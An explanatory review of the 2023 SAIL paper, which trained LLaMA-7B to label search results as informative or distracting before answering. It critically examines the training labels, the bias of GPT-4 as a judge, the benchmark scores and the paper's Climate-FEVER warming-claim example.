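# Search-augmented instruction learning (SAIL): training a language model to filter search results

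## What SAIL is and how the model was trained

Search-augmented instruction learning (SAIL) is a method for training a language model to answer requests using search results. The trained model writes a sentence that labels each result as informative or distracting, then writes its answer. A group at MIT and the Chinese University of Hong Kong introduced the method in May 2023 and applied it to LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). They called the resulting model SAIL-7B.

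*Search Augmented Instruction Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from two weaknesses of language models. The first is that their knowledge goes out of date. A model learns from text collected up to a certain day, and nothing later can inform its answers unless somebody retrains it. For example, 67 percent of LLaMA's training text came from web crawls of 2017 to 2020, and its copies of Wikipedia date from the summer of 2022 (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). So most of its training text was more than two years old when the model came out.

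The second weakness is that the answers show no sources. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) report in *Alpaca* that their model, built at Stanford on LLaMA-7B, named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. The wrong answer reads as smoothly as the right one would have, and the reader has no source to check it against.

An obvious remedy for both is grounding, which means basing an answer on supplied text and not only on what the model memorised in training. Connect the model to a search engine and it has fresh text to work from, and a source to show. The trouble, as Luo and colleagues see it, is that search engines also return pages that are off the topic or that contradict one another, and a model with no practice at sorting them can follow a bad result into a worse answer than it would have given alone. A closed collection such as Wikipedia is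 tidier. But an earlier paper from largely the same group had found Wikipedia too incomplete and too slow to update for many tasks. Commercial search engines cover far more, and outsiders cannot adjust how they rank pages. The group therefore left the search engine as it was and trained the model to cope with its output. (Earlier groups had trained models on retrieved text in other ways, mostly with closed collections.)

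Hongyin Luo and colleagues posted the SAIL preprint in May 2023, revised it in June, and published the final version that December in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Luo is first author of both versions. In the published version, Tianhua Zhang is second author and shares equal credit with Luo, Yung-Sung Chuang moves from second to third, and Danny Fox is no longer listed. The published version also adds two evaluations: 80 questions about news from after May 2023, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

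### Instructions and responses

A base model such as LLaMA continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. SAIL's pairs come from two earlier projects.

The instructions come from Alpaca. Taori and colleagues started with 175 pairs written by people, then gave samples of them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate similar ones until they had 52,000 different instructions. Luo and colleagues call the instructions "human-generated" in their conclusion, but people wrote only the 175 seeds.

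The responses come from *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023), by Peng, Li and colleagues at Microsoft. They kept Alpaca's instructions but replaced its answers with one response per instruction from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these pairs alone. The resulting model, LLaMA-7B-GPT4, is the most useful comparison for SAIL-7B because the two share a base model, instructions and responses, but only SAIL-7B trained with search results. SAIL adds both the search results and the sentences that label them, so LLaMA-7B-GPT4 is not a perfect control, and comparing the two models' scores cannot separate the effects of these additions.

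GPT-4 wrote the borrowed responses from the instructions alone, with no search results in its prompt. SAIL-7B therefore learns to generate answers that GPT-4 produced from memory. A search result can help the model predict an answer where the two overlap, but the training set has no example of a search result supplying a fact that GPT-4 lacked. This is a real gap for a method meant to bring in newer information, because the model has to generalise beyond its training examples to use such facts.

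### Adding the search results

Luo and colleagues built a search query from each instruction and any input that came with it, such as a paragraph to summarise. They cut the query off at 60 words to satisfy the search engine's limit. They then sent it to DuckDuckGo, a commercial web search engine, and also used it to search Wikipedia with BM25. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks passages by how often the query's words occur in them, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the passage's length.

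The group combined the top three DuckDuckGo results with the top two from Wikipedia. Each result consisted of a title and a short preview text. The group also collected each page's web address but never opened the page.

These queries are crude, and the results may have little to do with the task. For example, if the instruction is to shorten a paragraph, the query is the instruction plus the paragraph's opening words. Irrelevant results are partly useful for SAIL, though, because the model needs examples of them in training to learn to ignore them.

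From the pool of five, the group then drew a random number of results for each training example: none, one or two with a probability of 20 percent each, and three with a probability of 40 percent. The average is

0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 results per example.

This gives roughly 93,600 results to label across the 52,000 examples, and leaves about 10,400 examples with no results. These are like ordinary instruction-tuning examples, and presumably help the model keep answering sensibly when it is given no search results. If results are drawn without favouring either source, about three in five come from the web and the rest from Wikipedia. According to the paper, some examples have results from only one source.

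### Labelling results as informative or distracting

Nobody had labeled which of these results were useful, and paying people to do it would have been expensive, so the group used an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and scores how they are related. The first text entails the second if its truth would make the second likely to be true, and contradicts the second if its truth would make the second likely to be false. Otherwise the pair is neutral.

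Luo and Glass (2023) originally built this classifier for *Logic Against Bias*, to test whether entailment models reproduce fewer social stereotypes than models that compare texts by similarity. They trained it on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that each carry one of the three labels. The classifier receives a statement of the form "h is entailed by p" and returns scores for true, neutral and false. It is small, with about 350 million parameters. The version based on the language model RoBERTa was right on 89.0 percent of a MultiNLI test set, and the version based on DeBERTa, another language model, was right on 83.4 percent.

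To label a search result, SAIL gives the classifier the result and the GPT-4 response for that example. The result is labelled informative if the entailment score is higher than the contradiction score, and distracting otherwise. The neutral score is not used, although Luo and colleagues acknowledge that most of the classifier's predictions are neutral. They claim only that comparing the other two scores "can roughly indicate" whether a passage is useful.

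An example shows how rough this can get. Suppose the instruction is to name the capital of Tanzania, GPT-4 answers Dodoma, and the search returns two results. The results and scores below are invented.

| Invented search result | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) A page on Dodoma's climate and population | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | informative |
| (2) A travel guide to Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.05 | distracting |

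The classifier rates both passages as more than 90 percent neutral, and neither states what the capital is. Yet they receive opposite labels, on margins of 0.02 and 0.01, and these labels have exactly the same wording in the training data as the label for a passage that settles the question.

Luo and Glass had already observed that one option can score higher on entailment than another while both count as neutral. On their stereotype tests, the three-way verdict generally did better than the raw scores, which carried biases that the verdict removed. SAIL nevertheless uses the raw scores, probably because the three-way verdict would have marked most results neutral and left the model few labels to learn from. So many results may come out neutral partly because the classifier learned from pairs of sentences, while SAIL gives it a fragment of preview text and a complete GPT-4 response, which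 can run to several paragraphs.

The rule also makes each label depend on GPT-4's answer, and it ignores how reliable the source is. If GPT-4 had named Dar es Salaam in the example, the two labels would probably have swapped, even with the same passages. Similarly, the rule would tend to label a correct report of an event after GPT-4's training as distracting if the report contradicted GPT-4's answer.

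Luo and colleagues don't report how often a human reader would agree with the labels. They say their aim was to filter results without human labels, not to build a human-labelled dataset. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves the quality of some 93,600 labels unmeasured, and the model can only be judged by how it performs after training.

### The prompt and the training objective

The group used the labels to write a selection sequence for each example and placed it before the GPT-4 response. For the Tanzania example, the sequence would begin "Search result (1) is informative and search result (2) is distracting", followed by a statement that the answer will use result (1).

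The prompt opens with a fixed line telling the model to complete a request, followed by the search results, the instruction and the input. Each search result consists of a title and then a preview. The results run from lowest-ranked to highest, which puts the top one next to the instruction, where the authors expected the model to make better use of it. The prompt omits web addresses, so the model gets each page's title but not the site it comes from. Examples with no search results use the ordinary prompt that Peng and colleagues used.

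Training is next-token prediction, the same objective that produces a base model in the first place. A token is a word or a piece of one. Call the prompt x, the selection sequence s and the response r, and let y be s followed by r. In its standard form the loss that training reduces is

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every token of y. Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. There is no separate reward for getting a label right. The words "informative" and "distracting" are a few tokens among what may be several hundred, and most of the training signal comes from imitating GPT-4's response.

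The probability of the whole output splits into two parts:

p(s, r | x) = p(s | x) × p(r | x, s).

The second part provides the benefit SAIL aims for, because the response depends on the selection sequence and a good choice of results can steer the answer. The first part is difficult because the model has to produce the labels from the prompt alone, before any answer exists, whereas the entailment model could compare passages with the finished response. In the Tanzania example, the classifier only had to check whether a passage fitted the word "Dodoma", but SAIL-7B, in use, must choose between the two pages before it has generated that word.

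Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the entailment model cannot label results for a new question, because there is no target response yet, so SAIL-7B has to learn to judge them from its training examples. It may learn to notice which results fit the request. It may also learn to favour results that agree with the answer it would have given from memory. Training rewards both equally, provided that the answer in memory resembles GPT-4's. The two approaches lead to different choices on questions about recent events, for which the model has nothing useful in memory and search matters most.

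The published paper includes a sample of output from the finished model, SAIL-7B, for a claim about the pace of global warming. Given three search results, the model labels the first and third distracting and the second informative, writes that it will use the second "and my knowledge", and then gives its verdict on the claim. It does not explain the labels, and the paper lists this lack of explanation as the model's main limitation.

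### Cost and release

Training took little compute. Luo and colleagues made three passes through the 52,000 examples in 24 hours on four NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards, or 96 GPU-hours. With 32 examples per batch, this came to about 4,900 weight updates. The prompt, search results and response together had to fit within 1,600 tokens. For comparison, Taori and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca without search results in three hours on eight A100 cards, a faster type, for less than $100.

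The group also released most of what another team would need to repeat the work. The project's code repository, *Towards Robust Grounded Language Modeling*, contains the collected search results and a script that runs the entailment model over them to rebuild the training set, and it links to an online demo. The group wrote in the repository that it planned to release the model's weights "before July", as differences from LLaMA's weights. luohy (2023) posted *SAIL-7b* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 7 November 2023. In the repository, the group asks users to follow LLaMA's licence, which it gives as GPL-3.0, but the model's description page, *Search Augmented Instruction Learning (SAIL-7b) LLM*, lists the more permissive Apache 2.0.

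## Results on instruction following and question answering

Luo and colleagues compared SAIL-7B with LLaMA-7B-GPT4 and Vicuna. Vicuna is a chatbot that a team based largely at UC Berkeley made by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations, and it comes in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All the scores below date from 2023, and newer models have since overtaken all the models tested. The scores are useful now as evidence of whether the training method made a small model better at using search results than similar models without that training.

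### Instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge

The main test used 80 open-ended questions that the Vicuna team had collected for its own chatbot. These questions have no answer key, so the SAIL team had GPT-4 grade the answers. For each question, GPT-4 saw its own earlier answer and the tested model's answer side by side and scored both out of 10. The result is the tested model's score as a percentage of GPT-4's. The SAIL team then repeated the test using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) answers as the reference.

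With DuckDuckGo results in the prompt, SAIL-7B's score rose from 84 to 90 percent of GPT-4's, and from 98 to 103 percent of ChatGPT's. No other model reached 85 percent of GPT-4's score. Search lowered the scores of Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-7B-GPT4 relative to both models. Vicuna-13B gained slightly relative to GPT-4 but not to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT barely improved.

The drop in LLaMA-7B-GPT4's performance is the paper's best evidence that SAIL's training works, because that model is the closest to a control. Some of the drop may come from the prompt format, though, since LLaMA-7B-GPT4 was never trained on prompts containing search results, while SAIL-7B was trained on tens of thousands of them.

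Search also made SAIL-7B's answers longer, from an average of 207 words to 246. The paper doesn't specify whether these counts include the selection sequence. If they do, it could explain much of the difference, since the one in the global-warming example is 27 words long. Either way, GPT-4 may have rated the answers higher because they were longer. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reprints the Vicuna team's grading prompt, which SAIL's tests also used. It instructs GPT-4 to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", and a longer answer has more room for detail.

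GPT-4's bias towards longer answers varies with the test used to measure it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-4 rated the padded version higher in 2 of the 23 cases (8.7 percent), compared with 91.3 percent for GPT-3.5.

Pure repetition rarely misled GPT-4, but most long answers contain more than repetition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told one GPT-4 model to answer 805 instructions either concisely or in as much detail as possible. A GPT-4 judge then compared these answers with the same model's ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9 percent and the detailed ones 64.3 percent. The detailed answers may deserve some of that advantage, since they can contain more useful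 information. To estimate the effect of length, the group fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero narrowed the range to 41.9 to 51.6 percent and brought the ranking of models closer to one based on human votes.

Recent studies disagree on how much newer judge models favour longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models in *Reliability without Validity*. For every model, the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011, though they warn against generalising beyond their single grading prompt. The figure is surprisingly low, because people tend to pick the longer answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people chose the longer answer in 60.2 percent of comparisons, and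 12 judge models chose it in 64.9 percent on average. For overall quality, the judges' extra preference for length compared with people disappeared when the two lengths differed by less than 25 percent, and reached 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

The judge compared SAIL-7B's answers with a reference, separately for the versions with and without search. Their length relative to the reference could therefore have affected the scores, even though the 19 percent growth with search looks too small to matter by the PRIMEAPE figures. GPT-4's answers averaged 304 words, and search took SAIL-7B's from about a third shorter than that to about a fifth shorter. ChatGPT's averaged only 135 words, so SAIL-7B's went from 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, and many individual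 answers were probably more than twice as long. This makes the 103 percent against ChatGPT the less reliable of the two headline results.

Length probably explains some of SAIL-7B's gain, but it's hard to say how much. The paper gives the lengths of the other models' answers only without search. If search lengthened those answers too and their scores still fell, length probably wouldn't be the whole explanation.

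The order of the answers also affects the verdict. Wang and colleagues measured this with the same 80 questions, prompt and judge. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna-13B's answer to ChatGPT's on 51.3 percent of questions when Vicuna's came first, and on 23.8 percent when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, but on only 4 when Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B. Order therefore matters most in close contests, such as SAIL-7B against ChatGPT. This bias probably lowered SAIL-7B's scores, since Luo and colleagues describe a prompt with the reference answer first, and GPT-4 tends to favour the first answer. It would have lowered them with and without search, so it is unlikely to have produced the gain.

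GPT-4 may also favour its own style. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, although they had too little data to be sure of the cause. SAIL-7B was trained on GPT-4's responses, which could have helped it against Vicuna and ChatGPT. LLaMA-7B-GPT4 was trained on the same responses, so this bias is less likely to distort its comparison with SAIL-7B.

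Researchers disagree about how far to trust such a judge overall. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but that figure leaves out ties. Wang and colleagues counted ties and found that GPT-4 matched the majority of their three human raters on only 52.7 percent of questions. Individual raters matched the majority on 71.7 percent on average, helped by the fact that their own votes counted toward it.

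### Questions about recent news

A model can answer most of the Vicuna questions from memory, so they hardly test how well it uses search. The published version includes a better test, a set of 80 news questions that Luo and colleagues based on articles. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same on these questions, and SAIL-7B outscored both.

This could have been the paper's most important result, because success on these questions would suggest that SAIL-7B can take facts that GPT-4 lacked from search results, despite having no such examples in training. But GPT-4 was again the judge, and it had no information about the events. It could assess whether an answer was clear and specific, but had little basis for assessing whether it was true. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 does worse on this set because the questions need recent knowledge, and that this makes the scores less certain.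 They planned to add human graders in later work.

GPT-4's errors as a judge could have lowered or raised SAIL-7B's scores. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that was not trained on the latest COVID-19 guidelines and so prefers the outdated of two answers. GPT-4 could likewise have marked SAIL-7B down for a correct statement that contradicted GPT-4's training data. It could also have given SAIL-7B credit for a confident detail copied from an irrelevant preview.

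A reference answer would have helped with the grading. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference answer in the prompt, this fell to 3 of 20. The SAIL group could have drawn reference answers from the articles behind its news questions, but the grading prompt it describes contains only the question and the two responses.

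Correcting the judge's scores statistically would not have saved much work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. People would still have to grade at least 40 of the 80 comparisons, so they might as well grade them all. Raters in Wang and colleagues' study took about three minutes per comparison, so one person could have graded the whole set in roughly four hours. Without human grading, the news result is weak evidence.

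### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests can be scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Luo and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, and OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, which cover school science. Each model answered with no search results, then with the top three from Wikipedia, then with the top three from DuckDuckGo. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the three tests.

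| Model | No search | Wikipedia | DuckDuckGo | Change with DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 40.9 | 43.3 | 45.5 | +4.6 |
| LLaMA-7B-GPT4 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 47.2 | +2.7 |
| SAIL-7B | 49.5 | 49.8 | 50.7 | +1.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.0 | 50.0 | 50.7 | −0.3 |

These figures fit poorly with Luo and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the GPT-4-judged tests, that a model without search-augmented training has difficulty using what is valuable in search results. The two small models without that training gained two to four times as much from DuckDuckGo as SAIL-7B did. The group calls these gains slight and correctly points out that both models' averages stayed below 50 percent, but a final average doesn't measure how much search helped, which is what the conclusion is about.

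SAIL-7B was more accurate to begin with, so it had fewer wrong answers left to fix, and those were probably on harder questions. This doesn't fully explain why it gained less from search results. DuckDuckGo results closed a net 8 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy for Vicuna-7B, 5 percent for LLaMA-7B-GPT4 and only 2 percent for SAIL-7B.

The comparison with Vicuna-13B is better evidence for the paper's claim. Without search, Vicuna-13B scored only 1.5 points higher than SAIL-7B. Search improved SAIL-7B's accuracy but lowered Vicuna-13B's, most clearly on ARC-Challenge, where it fell from 53.2 to 51.8 percent with DuckDuckGo results. However, this is a single pair of models of different sizes, and the changes are small. Most of SAIL-7B's gain comes from OpenBookQA, where it rose from 49.2 to 52.0 percent, a difference of 14 questions out of 500. It gained 0.3 and 0.7 points on the other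 two tests.

SAIL-7B's lead over LLaMA-7B-GPT4 was largest without search results, at 5.0 points, and fell to 3.5 points with DuckDuckGo results. On these tests, SAIL's training seems to have improved question answering in general more than the use of search results. The paper has no experiment that isolates the reason. Practice at relating passages to answers may help even when there are no passages, or the two training runs may have used different settings.

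Luo and colleagues also write that SAIL-7B improves on all three tasks with search results. This is true with DuckDuckGo, but with Wikipedia its CommonsenseQA score fell from 51.5 to 51.0, a drop small enough to be noise. Vicuna-13B without search has the best average in the table, although it is nearly twice SAIL-7B's size.

### TruthfulQA

The group fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to grade answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, as is usual for this benchmark. The two scores are the share of answers that are truthful and the share that are both truthful and informative. The second is included because a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer.

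| Model | Search | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-7B | yes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | yes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | yes | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Vicuna-7B | no | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-65B | no | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-7B | no | 0.33 | 0.29 |

SAIL-7B comes first on both scores, but its lead in truthfulness over Vicuna-13B is only 0.02. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is

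√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.73 × 0.27/817) ≈ 0.016.

The other scores with search have almost the same error. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about √2 × 0.016 ≈ 0.022, so the lead over Vicuna-13B is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The 0.04 lead on the combined score is a little under two standard errors, and SAIL-7B's 0.05 lead in truthfulness over Vicuna-7B with search is a little over two. All the models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but the paper reports only totals.

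Search had a much clearer effect on Vicuna-7B, raising its truthfulness by 0.12, about five standard errors, even though the model had not been trained to use search results. TruthfulQA may be an easy case for search, because many of its questions concern well-known myths that plenty of web pages debunk.

Luo and colleagues also point out that the 7B models with search beat LLaMA-65B, which is about nine times their size. But Vicuna-7B already matched LLaMA-65B without search, so instruction tuning probably accounts for much of this result.

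The paper gives no TruthfulQA score for SAIL-7B without search, so it doesn't show how much search helped the model. SAIL-7B scored well above Vicuna-7B on the multiple-choice tests when neither had search results. If the same was true on TruthfulQA, search raised SAIL-7B's score by less than the gap between 0.56 and 0.73 suggests, and perhaps by less than it raised Vicuna-7B's.

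## Fact-checking, trustworthiness and transparency

Fact-checking means comparing a claim with evidence, so the ability to sort search results ought to help more here than in the question-answering tests. Luo and colleagues also claim that SAIL teaches a model to rely on trustworthy sources and makes the model's answers more transparent. They report good accuracy scores but offer much weaker support for these two broader claims.

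### The UniLC scores

The group used UniLC, a benchmark that several of the same researchers had introduced earlier in 2023. It combines four existing datasets. In two of them, the model has to say whether claims about climate change (Climate-FEVER) or public health (PubHealth) are factual. The other two cover what the group calls fairness. One tests whether the model detects hate speech in posts from a white supremacist forum, and the other, Social Bias Frames, tests whether it recognises stereotypes. The models saw no worked examples before answering.

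The paper reports accuracy and F1. If P is the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right and R is the share of true positives that it finds, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is useful when one verdict is much more common than the other. A model that almost always gives the common verdict can be accurate overall, but its F1 for the rare verdict will be low. The table gives each model's accuracy, then its F1, without search results.

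| Model | Climate-FEVER | PubHealth | Hate speech | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 57.9 / 38.8 | 60.6 / 56.6 | 55.9 / 68.5 | 74.5 / 84.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.4 / 42.5 | 54.4 / 57.7 | 57.7 / 69.6 | 72.3 / 82.9 |
| LLaMA-7B-GPT4 | 58.8 / 46.6 | 59.9 / 57.5 | 62.3 / 72.3 | 74.8 / 84.4 |
| SAIL-7B | 63.5 / 51.0 | 69.2 / 63.6 | 70.1 / 75.1 | 76.4 / 83.9 |

SAIL-7B has the highest accuracy on all four datasets. Luo and colleagues make a minor error in writing that it also has the highest F1 on all four, since its F1 on social bias is third, half a point behind that of LLaMA-7B-GPT4. On hate speech, SAIL-7B leads LLaMA-7B-GPT4 by 7.8 points of accuracy, even though the task hardly depends on looking things up. As on the multiple-choice tests, SAIL's training seems to have made the model better in general.

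The group then added DuckDuckGo results for the two fact-checking datasets. These are the averages:

| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | F1, no search | F1, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 59.2 | 58.9 | 47.7 | 53.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 52.9 | 51.9 | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-7B-GPT4 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| SAIL-7B | 66.4 | 68.3 | 57.3 | 59.9 |

With search, SAIL-7B beats LLaMA-7B-GPT4 by 9.0 points of accuracy, and the paper presents this lead as evidence that search-augmented fine-tuning is effective. But SAIL-7B leads by 7.1 points without search, so search accounts for the other 1.9.

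The F1 scores are even less favourable to the paper's argument. Search raised SAIL-7B's average F1 by about 2.5 points, compared with 2.9 for LLaMA-7B-GPT4 and 5.9 for Vicuna-7B. Only Vicuna-13B gained less, at 1.6. The paper's text cites LLaMA-7B-GPT4's 3.0-point loss of accuracy on Climate-FEVER and Vicuna-13B's 4.1-point loss on PubHealth as evidence that search results distract models not trained to filter them, but it doesn't mention that LLaMA-7B-GPT4 gained 2.9 points on PubHealth, almost twice SAIL-7B's gain.

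SAIL-7B is the only model whose accuracy and F1 both rose on both datasets, but the gains are small. Its accuracy on Climate-FEVER rose by 2.3 points. Even if the test used all 1,535 claims in that dataset, the difference between two accuracies near 65 percent would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, treating the errors as independent.

### What a Climate-FEVER label means

All these scores depend on the datasets' labels, and those in Climate-FEVER are weaker than "factual" and "unfactual" suggest. For *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) collected claims from the web, drawing equally on scientifically informed and sceptical sources, and asked climate scientists which claims evidence could help settle. For each of the 1,535 remaining claims, a program retrieved five sentences from Wikipedia. At least two people then marked each sentence as supporting the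 claim, refuting it or giving too little information.

These marks determine the claim's label. A claim is "supported" if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it, and "refuted" in the reverse case. A claim with both kinds of sentence is "disputed", and a claim with neither has "not enough info". The label therefore summarizes five Wikipedia sentences, and the annotators often disagreed about those. Their average agreement was 0.334 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Diggelmann and colleagues write that nobody can assign a final verdict to such a claim, and that they made the claim labels only to measure a baseline.

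Of the climate claims, 655 were labelled supported, 253 refuted, 153 disputed and 474 not enough information. Luo and colleagues don't specify how they reduced these four labels to two. If they kept just the supported and refuted claims, in the original proportions, a program that called every claim factual would be right 72 percent of the time (655 out of 908). That program would never catch a false claim, yet it would score higher than SAIL-7B with search, which managed 65.8 percent. This suggests that SAIL-7B was far from being a dependable checker of climate claims.

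Other groups report different label counts. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests DAVinCI, which combines attribution (showing which source supports a statement) with verification, on the same number of Climate-FEVER claims. The paper lists 375 as supported, 164 as refuted and 996 as lacking enough information. Climate-FEVER scores from different papers may therefore come from different tasks.

Climate-FEVER also gives a reason to worry about SAIL's training labels. Diggelmann and colleagues trained an entailment classifier on FEVER, an older dataset of short claims that annotators wrote for it. Choosing among three labels, the classifier was right on about 78 percent of FEVER's test claims but only 39 percent of Climate-FEVER's. They suspect that accuracy fell mainly because FEVER's claims are artificial and Climate-FEVER's are real. SAIL similarly applied its own classifier to web previews, which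 differ from the text that classifier was trained on.

### The warming claim

Luo and colleagues open their paper with an example from Climate-FEVER: "However the warming trend is slower than most climate models have forecast". The search returned three results:

1. A timeline of reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The preview quotes the 2007 report, which called warming "unequivocal".
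2. A news story about a study that used machine learning. The planet, it says, could cross critical warming thresholds "sooner than previous models have predicted".
3. A paper on "constrained" climate projections, which indicate less warming and a slower loss of snow cover.

SAIL-7B labelled only the news story informative and answered that the claim was not factual, because warming had been faster than many climate models predicted. Climate-FEVER labels the claim "refuted", so the answer counts as correct.

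However, the evidence doesn't support the answer. The claim compares past warming with what models forecast. The news story compares a new forecast with older ones, and it concerns thresholds that had not yet been reached. SAIL-7B treated this statement about the future as one about the past, but the story could be accurate even if past warming had been slower than every model predicted.

The snow-cover paper also compares forecasts with each other, but its result points the other way. Constrained projections are forecasts that researchers have narrowed down, usually by checking models against observations, and here they were lower. If such comparisons are evidence about the claim, this result supports it about as much as the news story refutes it. SAIL-7B used the result that matched the dataset's label and dismissed the one that didn't. The SAIL paper's caption likewise states that the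 snow-cover result contains nothing that supports or refutes the claim.

The caption changed between versions. In the preprint of *SAIL*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2023) wrote only that the news story "disagrees with the claim". In the published version they quoted the phrase about previous models, acknowledged that the word "most" in the claim complicates matters, and maintained that the news story was the most suitable of the three results. They added that the IPCC timeline looked obsolete. This defence may answer an objection about how many models the claim covers, but it doesn't address the difference between observed warming and forecasts. The news story might still be the best of the three results, but in that case the right conclusion was that the search had not settled the question.

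Better evidence was available. The sentence comes from an October 2019 article in the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper. Climate scientists reviewed the article for a fact-checking site in Science Feedback's *Telegraph article on climate change mixes accurate and unsupported, inaccurate claims*. Peter Thorne of Maynooth University called the sentence "demonstrably untrue", and Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher, called it "generally not accurate". Both compared observed temperatures with model forecasts and found them close. Hausfather also discussed a 1990 IPCC forecast that was too high. It projected warming of about 0.26 °C per decade, while the observed rate up to 2017 was about 0.19 °C. Most of that gap disappears after correcting for the IPCC's assumption that the warming effect of greenhouse gases would grow faster than it did.

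The answer also depends on the period. The Max Planck Society's *Global warming slowdown* states that warming in the 21st century had been significantly slower than all the models predicted, and attributes this to random variation rather than systematic error in the models. Hausfather (2024), in *Factcheck*, finds growing evidence that warming sped up over the following years, broadly in line with the latest models. A careful answer to the claim would be "mostly no, although it looked that way for a while".

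Two of the commercial systems in the paper's example came closer to this than SAIL-7B did. GPT-4 rated the claim "potentially factual" but in need of context. Perplexity, an AI search engine, rated it partially factual and explained that models since 1973 had generally been skilful, though some were too high and others too low. The caption describes the commercial models as distracted. Their answers were wrong by the dataset's label, but they gave better reasons than SAIL-7B did.

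The label itself is partly a matter of luck. The first of the five Wikipedia sentences attached to the claim is about a 1959 forecast of carbon dioxide levels, and the annotators rightly found it uninformative. In Hugging Face's *climate fever* listing, two similar claims about slow warming are also labelled refuted, but a more extreme one, that models predicted about three times the warming seen since 1988, is labelled supported. The first sentence counted in its favour gives a range of model forecasts, which can't show how much warming took place.

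Science Feedback's page quotes many sentences that appear in Climate-FEVER in the same order, in one case with the same editorial insertion, so the dataset's collectors probably took them from the fact-check. A model tested with web search could therefore find the experts' verdict on one of these claims and score well by copying it. The search didn't return the verdict in the paper's example, and SAIL-7B's small gain suggests that this was either rare or not much help.

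### Relevance, agreement and reliability

Luo and colleagues use "informative" and "trustworthy" almost interchangeably. They present the selection sequence as a way to focus the model on "trustworthy and informative" results, but the entailment model that produces its labels has no information about who published a page.

A passage is relevant if it bears on the question. It agrees with the reference answer if it makes that answer more likely to be true. A source is reliable if what it publishes is usually correct. SAIL's training labels approximate agreement, so a passage's label may not match its relevance or its source's reliability. The table applies the labelling rule to four real pages about the warming claim, with "the claim is false" as the reference answer. The labels in the table are estimates, since nobody has run the classifier on these pages.

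| Page | Relevant? | Agrees with the reference? | Reliable source? | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Feedback's review | yes | yes | yes | informative |
| Max Planck Society's release | yes | no | yes | distracting |
| The *Telegraph* article | yes | no | poor on this topic | distracting |
| The news story SAIL-7B used | loosely | on the surface | unclear from the preview | informative |

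The Max Planck release, a research organisation's account of a real slowdown, would get the same label as the *Telegraph* article, which six scientists criticised for errors and false balance. Someone checking the claim couldn't tell from the label that they should read the first and be wary of the second.

GPT-4 also generated the reference answers for SAIL's training, and its response to this claim was "potentially factual". If the claim had been a training example, the rule would have compared the passages with that response and might well have labelled the Max Planck release informative.

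SAIL-7B could hardly learn to judge sources, because its prompt has no field for a result's site or date. The authors dismiss the IPCC timeline partly because of its age, but the model could infer its age only from the year in the preview. Adding the site and date to each result would be easy, but finding training labels that reward the model for using them would be harder. Labels based on agreement with GPT-4 do so only where GPT-4 agrees with reliable sources.

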